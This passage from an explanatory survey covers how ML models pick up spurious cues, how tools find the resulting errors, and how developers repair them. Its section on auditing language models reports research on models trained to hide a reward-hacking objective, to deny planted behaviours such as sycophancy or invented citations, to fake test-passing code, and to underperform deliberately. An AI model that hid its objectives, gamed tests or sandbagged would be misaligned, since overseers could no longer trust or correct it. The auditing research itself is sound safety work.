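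Jain and colleagues first tried this method on faults they had planted. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using pictures in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the data set but 89 per cent of the pictures the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they took 20 broad classes and removed most of the pictures of one kind of animal or object from each, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The method's top caption named that kind in 80 per cent of the classes.

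They also applied the method to ordinary image collections where they had planted nothing. In one, it identified white cats on grass and black dogs as difficult. In another, it found that having a person in the picture affected how well a model recognised a tench, a kind of fish. To check these descriptions, the researchers used CLIP to find the test pictures closest to each caption. The model was less accurate on those closest to the captions for difficult pictures.

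The most useful result concerns chest X-rays that showed no effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Those flagged as likely errors looked blurrier and darker than the rest, and the researchers found that most were taken with the beam passing from front to back, as hospitals often do when a patient is too ill to stand. Front-to-back images made up 38 per cent of the X-rays without effusion but 55 per cent of those the model got wrong. The model was wrong on 12.6 per cent of all X-rays without effusion, so its error rate was about 18 per cent for front-to-back images and 9 per cent for the others. It may have treated the beam's direction as a sign of illness, or it may have done worse because the images were less clear.

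The captioning step can miss unsuspected cues because it can only choose from captions that somebody has supplied. For the faces, these included age, gender and other facial attributes. If none of the supplied captions mentioned chest drains, the step could not produce one that did. The method also finds only the most prominent pattern in each class.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use CLIP and similar models in a different way. Their tool, Domino, sorts the pictures into groups that are alike in appearance, true label and predicted label. For a picture with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ, it gives the following probability:

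P = Σⱼ P(group j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The vertical bar means "given", so P(z | j) is how typical the picture's appearance is of group j. The setting γ determines how much the labels matter. If γ were zero, Domino would group pictures by appearance alone. Higher values favour groups in which the model makes the same kind of error. Domino adjusts the groups until the probabilities fit the whole set of pictures as well as possible, then chooses a phrase from a long list to describe each group.

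To measure how often this works, the researchers built 1,235 test settings with a known weak subgroup, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings the subgroup was rare, in others its labels contained errors, and in others the right answer was correlated with another feature. Domino found the subgroup in 36 per cent of the settings, and no earlier method found it in more than 23 per cent. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the subgroup correctly in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of fault.

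Domino's grouping was weaker on the photographs with a correlated feature, the case closest to a spurious association, where it did worse than a baseline that sorts cases by true and predicted label. This is probably because a strong cue already makes the errors alike. If a bird detector relies on the sky, most of the pictures it wrongly labels as birds will show empty skies, and anyone who looks through those errors will see the pattern.

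All these searches depend on errors in the test set. If every happy recording has a cough and no other recording does, a cough detector will classify them all correctly, leaving the searches no errors to group. A heatmap could still highlight the cough. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give users a false sense of security, because a model may be failing on subgroups that the tool missed.

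### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A group of pictures is useful only if somebody can work out what it means. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students with machine-learning experience. The model had to find objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli in ordinary photographs, and the researchers had not planted any faults.

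Each student saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. Some groups came from Domino, some from another search tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know which were which. For each group, they described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then gathered pictures matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on pictures of that object in general.

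| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

These figures cover the 136 of the 180 descriptions for which the researchers could find at least 15 matching pictures. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The random errors led to a real weakness surprisingly often, about a third of the time, without any tool. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a company that acted on one might spend months collecting the wrong data.

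The students could not judge whether a description was correct by how well it fitted the pictures. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools look for errors, and so may return an unrepresentative sample of a group. Suppose that a model finds 90 of 100 stop signs in snow. If the tool returns mainly the ten it missed, the user will see a consistent set of failures and conclude that snow causes them.

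Three students described each group the tools produced, and all three descriptions matched for only 25 per cent of the groups. Differing descriptions might be useful if a team tested all of them, but a single reviewer could easily settle on the wrong one.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Some apparent weaknesses are due to chance, and a search that compares many groups will find more of them. Suppose that a model is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of picture, and that somebody checks 100 separate groups of 50 pictures. Each group should contain about five errors. The chance that a given group contains ten or more, which would make the model look at least 10 points worse than it is, is about 2.5 per cent. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 100 groups is

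1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

On average, two or three groups will look weak although the model has no weakness at all. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the acceptable chance of one by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall chance below 5 per cent across 100 groups, the limit for each group is 0.05 per cent, which in this example means at least 14 errors in 50 pictures. This removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses most of the real problems. If the model were right 80 per cent of the time on one group, the chance of reaching 14 errors would be only about 11 per cent.

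It is usually better to treat the groups a tool finds as suspicions and test them on new pictures. With 200 new pictures from each suspicious group, a sound group should produce about 20 errors and a weak one about 40, so chance alone would rarely make one look like the other. The new pictures must come from outside the set the tool searched, because the tool formed its groups around the errors in that set. If a subgroup is rare, collecting 200 examples may take more work than any other step.

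### Auditing language models with planted behaviour

A chatbot's answers are often hard to sort into right and wrong, so these searches do not apply to it directly. Researchers have instead tested auditing tools by having one team train a model to behave in some undesirable way while others try to discover the behaviour.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The researchers also cannot repeat the exercise with people who already know the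 answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and planted each one in four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, the stricter of which penalised admissions directly.

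The agent could always chat with the model. In most runs it also had one extra tool:

- **Prefilling** forces the model to continue from an opening that the agent has written.
- **User sampling** makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Text completion** has the model continue raw text outside the chat format.
- **Steering** changes the model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest.
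- **Sparse autoencoders** break that activity down into features that people can interpret.
- **Activation oracles** are models that describe another model's internal activity in words.

In some runs, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for one of the first three tools, and the agent received all the results at once. The researchers call these versions of the tools "scaffolded". At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

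| Extra tool | Access to internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internals helped less than many researchers might hope. On the models easiest to audit, the five tools that used this access raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training against admitting faults, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty misled the agent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

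Access to a model's internals matters for some behaviours. In a game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. One of the behaviours Sheshadri and colleagues studied was scepticism towards proposals to regulate AI. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two scaffolded tools that did not use the model's internals.

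In the behaviour closest to a hidden failure mode, the model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write messages as a user, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model often wrote as someone who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such people. These messages therefore reflected the training data and suggested to the agent whom it should pretend to be.

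The agent sometimes had the evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoders revealed activity related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model that became more and more enthusiastic, which the agent mistook for sycophancy. Johnson and colleagues' students had similar difficulty turning a group of pictures into the right description. A more capable agent might do better, so these success rates may understate what the tools can do.

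### Planted faults and natural ones

When researchers plant the faults themselves, they can count how many a tool misses. With natural faults, they can check whether a reported weakness is real, but they cannot count the missed ones. Domino found 36 per cent of the planted subgroups, while 73 per cent of the descriptions that people wrote with its help were correct. The first figure is the share of known faults that the tool found, and the second is the share of reported faults that were real. Nobody can calculate the first figure for the giraffes and skis, because there is no complete list of the model's weaknesses.

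Domino's results also give some reason to trust tests with planted faults, because the tool did better than earlier ones on those tests and later helped people find natural errors. Sheshadri and colleagues make a more limited case for such tests with language models, arguing that repeatable trials are the practical way to compare tools as long as the trials include models trained in many different ways.

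The sceptical view is that the results of these trials mainly reflect how the fault was planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says that results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviour will also help with natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues' own results support the first point. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. On models trained on example conversations and given the stricter training against admissions, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

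Natural faults probably resemble the second group more. The horse classifier learned from pictures with a copyright tag, not from documents stating that it relied on the tag, so a tool that works by getting a model to reproduce such documents would find nothing.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) offers further evidence that the way a fault is planted affects how easily it is found. A model organism is a model given a deliberate fault so that researchers can study it. The researchers planted gender and race biases in models for clinical tasks and had an AI agent look for them. Black-box audits did better on models whose outputs stated the bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about the bias. This suggests that natural faults may be harder to find if they occur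 in models that otherwise work well. But among the models with a race bias, those that were more accurate at their task revealed more, so the evidence is mixed.

Planted faults could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They may be easier because training on a narrow task changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. The agent also knew that a fault existed, which a real auditor would not know. They may be harder because the researchers trained these models to hide their behaviour, whereas an X-ray network that relies on chest drains has not been trained to hide it. An agent would also have failed the test if it had reported a genuine flaw already present in Llama instead of the planted one.

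For spurious associations, failures on planted faults may be more informative than successes. Adebayo and colleagues chose models that depended heavily on a single cue. People who could not confidently reject those models would probably struggle with one that used a cue only slightly. A fairer test would use natural faults that have since been discovered, such as the goblins in OpenAI's models, and give the original models to investigators who had never heard of the faults.

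## Can the association be removed once it is known?

Developers can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue if they know what the cue is and have some examples in which it points to the wrong answer. On a standard test with bird pictures, the best repairs raise accuracy on the group of pictures the model classifies worst from about 75 per cent to more than 90. These repairs usually lower average accuracy a little, and they can make the model depend more on another cue that nobody has labelled.

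### Changing the data

The most direct repair is to change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. The Waterbirds collection has 4,795 training pictures, in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The four combinations of bird and background contain 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 pictures, with waterbirds on land the smallest group. A developer can subsample by keeping those 56 pictures and a random 56 from each of the other groups. The background then no longer indicates the kind of bird, but only 224 pictures are left.

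Reweighting keeps all the pictures but gives each picture in the smallest group about 62 times the weight of a picture in the largest. A large network can undo much of the benefit by memorising those few pictures. Even so, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that subsampling and reweighting did as well as the best specialised methods of the time and trained faster.

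Somebody first has to label the cue, for example by marking whether each X-ray shows a chest drain. There also have to be exceptions to the association. In the pneumonia project, these would have been asthmatics who did not get prompt care, and no hospital could ethically create such cases.

Where exceptions are rare, developers can create them by editing images, for instance by pasting a waterbird onto a forest. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks on pictures edited this way, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.1 to 94.0 per cent. These edits were exact because the Waterbirds pictures are themselves birds pasted onto backgrounds. When an image generator made the edits, accuracy reached only 80.0 per cent. Across the test collections, only 14 to 43 per cent of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. On CelebA, a collection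 of celebrity faces, generated edits did not help.

Bad edits can also do harm. In a version of Waterbirds with a second cue, a watermark, Alavi replaced the backgrounds and then, in 5 per cent of the pictures, swapped in the wrong kind of bird without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Alavi checked 50 edits of this kind and all were bad, so a person inspecting them would have rejected them. Alavi reviewed the results but used AI tools to draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be useful.

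### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, leave the data alone and change the training objective. Instead of the average loss over all examples, their method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises

R(w) = max over groups g of [ (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and the sum covers only those examples. In words, the procedure works out the average loss in each group separately, takes the largest, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

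Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on Waterbirds is 0.05 in the two large groups, 0.9 on landbirds on water and 1.5 on waterbirds on land. The average loss over all training images is about 0.10. Halving the loss on waterbirds on land would lower that average by less than 0.01, so ordinary training puts little weight on that group. The same change would lower the worst-group objective from 1.5 to 0.9, because landbirds on water would then have the highest loss.

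These are the test results on Waterbirds:

| Training settings | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, the network can fit every training picture, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the new objective has almost nothing left to correct. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points ahead. Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO does no better than ordinary training under these conditions therefore fits the CelebA result but not the Waterbirds one.

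The penalty in the second row is 10,000 times its usual strength, which prevents the network from fitting all the training pictures. Under this penalty, ordinary training loses accuracy on the rare groups, while group DRO maintains it. The group DRO network was still 15.4 points less accurate on new pictures from the smallest group than on that group's training pictures. For the largest group, the gap was 1.0 point. The smallest group has only 56 training examples, and a better objective does not make up for that shortage.

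Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 pictures. Developers also usually have to train the whole network several times to find good settings.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image network first turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the features were shape and background, with weights a and b. If a network has learned both features, a developer can repair it by changing only b.

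In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2, so anyone tracking only the average would have thought the change made the model worse.

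The success suggests that the network could already recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained with the usual strong association scored 73.8 per cent on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7 per cent with grey ones. A network that had seen no exceptions in training improved from 38.4 to 94 per cent. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7 per cent on the grey pictures, so the association had hardly affected what the other two had learned about birds.

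These networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned a good deal about birds. The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it worked much less well if the image was a car or truck.

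Alavi found a clearer failure in a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, using pictures that contained four artificial cues. Retraining its last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0 per cent, whereas retraining the whole network on such pictures gave 71.3 per cent. The original network had apparently never learned to recognise the animals well, so a new last layer had little to use.

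### Guessing the groups from errors

Labelling the groups is expensive, so several methods try to infer them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) first trains an ordinary model briefly and lists the training examples it gets wrong. Because a model tends to learn the easy cue first, many of these are exceptions to it, such as waterbirds on land. The method then trains a second model from the start, with the listed examples repeated many times. Averaged over four tasks, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points, 75 per cent of the improvement that group DRO achieved.

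Kirichenko and colleagues compared the main repairs by worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, the spurious cue is the presence of words such as "never".

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Subsampling | Training and development sets | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and development sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
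| Last-layer retraining | Development set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Development set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |

Just Train Twice still needs group labels to choose when to stop training the first model and how often to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled development set. *SAGE* (2026) lists the method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1 per cent with these labels and 40.6 per cent without them, which is no better than ordinary training. A developer without labels would probably choose settings by average accuracy, which favours models that use the cue.

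Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Using the labels to choose a model is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its method had the best worst-group accuracy of those it compared on four image collections, but it used group labels to choose the final version of every method, including those meant to work without them.

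Some recent work avoids group labels altogether. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) alters every training picture slightly in the same way after training has finished. The network's answer changes far more often on the exceptions, because it fitted those one by one and has no general rule for them. Giving these pictures more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, about four-fifths of the gain Kumar achieved using the true groups, which raised it to 85.8 per cent. The network's answer would presumably change just as easily on wrongly labelled pictures, so in a messier collection the method might give extra weight to mistakes.

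*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) describes another approach that doesn't need labels. It uses other models to find possible ways to divide each class, then tests the model under repair to see which divisions affect it. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy in images, language, speech and medical imaging.

### When one cue replaces another

Waterbirds has one spurious cue, but real pictures often have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars collection to test repairs on two cues at once. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95 per cent of the training pictures. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches in 95 per cent, independently of the background. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network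 lost when one or both cues were misleading.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A developer who knew only about the background and corrected for it would have made the network more than twice as vulnerable to a misleading object. Just Train Twice, which guesses the groups, did not avoid the problem. Networks learned the background first and the object slightly later, so the method reduced reliance on one or the other depending on whether its first model trained for one or two passes through the data.

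Alavi explains the effect with a simple sum. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car's shape adds 1 point towards the right answer, and that the background and the object each add 2 points when they match the car and subtract 2 when they don't. A sedan in an alley beside a cow scores 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the network is right. If a repair removes the influence of the background, which had been offsetting that of the cow, the score falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the network is wrong.

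For a sedan on a forest road beside a cow, the same repair raises the score from −3 to −1, so the answer is still wrong but by a smaller margin. Alavi proves that in a linear model of this kind, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. The table is consistent with this, because both partial repairs helped when both cues were misleading. In practice, whether a partial repair helps overall depends on which pictures are common. Sedans beside cows may appear far more often in alleys than on forest roads.

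Li and colleagues also found the problem in ImageNet, where nobody had planted a cue. Many training pictures of cartons had a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks rely less on texture but slightly more on the watermark.

Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each known cue and combines the layers according to which cue seems to be disturbed in a picture. On UrbanCars, it reduced the losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The developer does not have to label any pictures by cue but must know the number and kind of cues. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests of repairs mostly confirm that a model avoids particular known cues and do not establish that it now uses the right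 ones.

### Whether the tests of repairs agree

Bell and colleagues examined published results for 22 methods and found that the method with the best score on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was second worst on another image collection, NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on these two collections were negatively correlated.

They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different repairs should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank the repairs similarly. To measure the difficulty that comes from the spurious association, they use

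K = log [ P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model) ]

where both probabilities refer to test examples from the worst group. K is high when a model trained to ignore the cue predicts these labels much better than an ordinary one does. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. The spurious association is therefore probably not what makes NICO++ hard, which would explain much of the disagreement. MultiNLI failed the third requirement, and a collection of ImageNet pictures with varied backgrounds failed all three.

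Reweighting, resampling and group DRO were among the few methods that did well fairly consistently. For a new problem, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. This gave the best or joint best result on five of eight collections. The gains were mostly small, and on one collection the method chosen this way scored almost eight points lower than simple resampling. Calculating K also requires group labels, so a developer who does not know the cue cannot follow this advice.

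### Repairs to language models

The same repairs work on language models that classify text, though often less well. Last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent on MultiNLI. When the task was to recognise abusive comments and the spurious cue was any mention of religion, race or sex, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent, but average accuracy fell by about five points.

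Training on rewritten examples has helped modestly. Alavi trained a model on MultiNLI with 12 kinds of rewriting and tested it on HANS, the word-overlap test. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 64.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Using all 12 kinds worked at least as well as trying to select the relevant ones. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for handling several cues at once in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It claims only to reduce reliance on those cues.

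Chatbots are harder to repair because their answers do not fall into a few labelled groups. According to the 2024 survey, it was also unclear how to remove a spurious association from a model that developers first train on general data and then fine-tune. In practice, companies change the training data and rewards. OpenAI did both to get rid of the goblins, but it also instructed its programming tool not to mention them. Such an instruction suppresses the mentions but leaves the learned preference in the model's parameters. Developers can also overcorrect, as some did when adjusting reward models for length.

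### When the association stays unknown

No method can always identify a spurious association from the training data alone. If every cow in the training data is on grass and every camel is on sand, the task could be to name either the animal or the ground. Supervisors who cannot rule out a spurious association can still limit the damage it causes.

**Abstention** means the system gives no answer when its confidence is low or the input looks unfamiliar, and passes the case to a person. Watson abstained by not buzzing when its confidence was too low. Staff need time to handle the referred cases, and abstention depends on the model's confidence being lower where it is wrong.

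The earlier model relied on a cue and made 35 errors in the 50 cases out of 1,000 where the cue was misleading. If it refers its 100 least confident cases to human reviewers, and those include all 50, they can correct all 35 errors. If the model is as confident in the 50 misleading cases as in any others, only about five of them will be among the 100, and the reviewers will see three or four of the errors.

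Some evidence suggests that the better outcome is possible. In one version of Alavi's method, the only warning signs were low confidence and disagreement between two copies of a model. In all nine runs with exact edits, these signs led to the same cues as labelled errors did. But the training data in those runs contained exceptions to the association, which gave the models some basis for lower confidence. If every cheerful speaker in the training data coughs, a model may label a cheerful speaker who does not cough as unhappy with high confidence. Checks for unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness, because an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain can look like thousands of ordinary X-rays.

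**Outcome monitoring** compares the model's answers with what happened later. It can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, if someone also follows up the cases the model cleared or rejected. For example, a bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its model turns down. Suppose it approves 200 of them, and 20 have recently moved house. If 18 of those 20 repay, compared with 60 per cent of the others, the model is probably wrong about people who move. The bank loses money on the loans that go bad, and it will find this fault only if it thinks to compare people who moved with people who didn't.

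Monitoring is slow when outcomes take years, and its results are misleading when the model's advice changes the outcome. If a hospital treats every patient the model flags and they all recover, it may not be able to tell from its records which patients the treatment saved and which were false alarms.

**Limiting use** reduces the harm from faults that the other measures miss. A hospital might let a network move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue but still require a radiologist to clear each patient. Radiologists then lose most of the time they would have saved, and a patient whose collapsed lung the network misses may still wait longer than before. A company can also restrict a system to the places where it has tested it, but this fails if conditions there change, for example when a factory updates the software that processes its inspection pictures.
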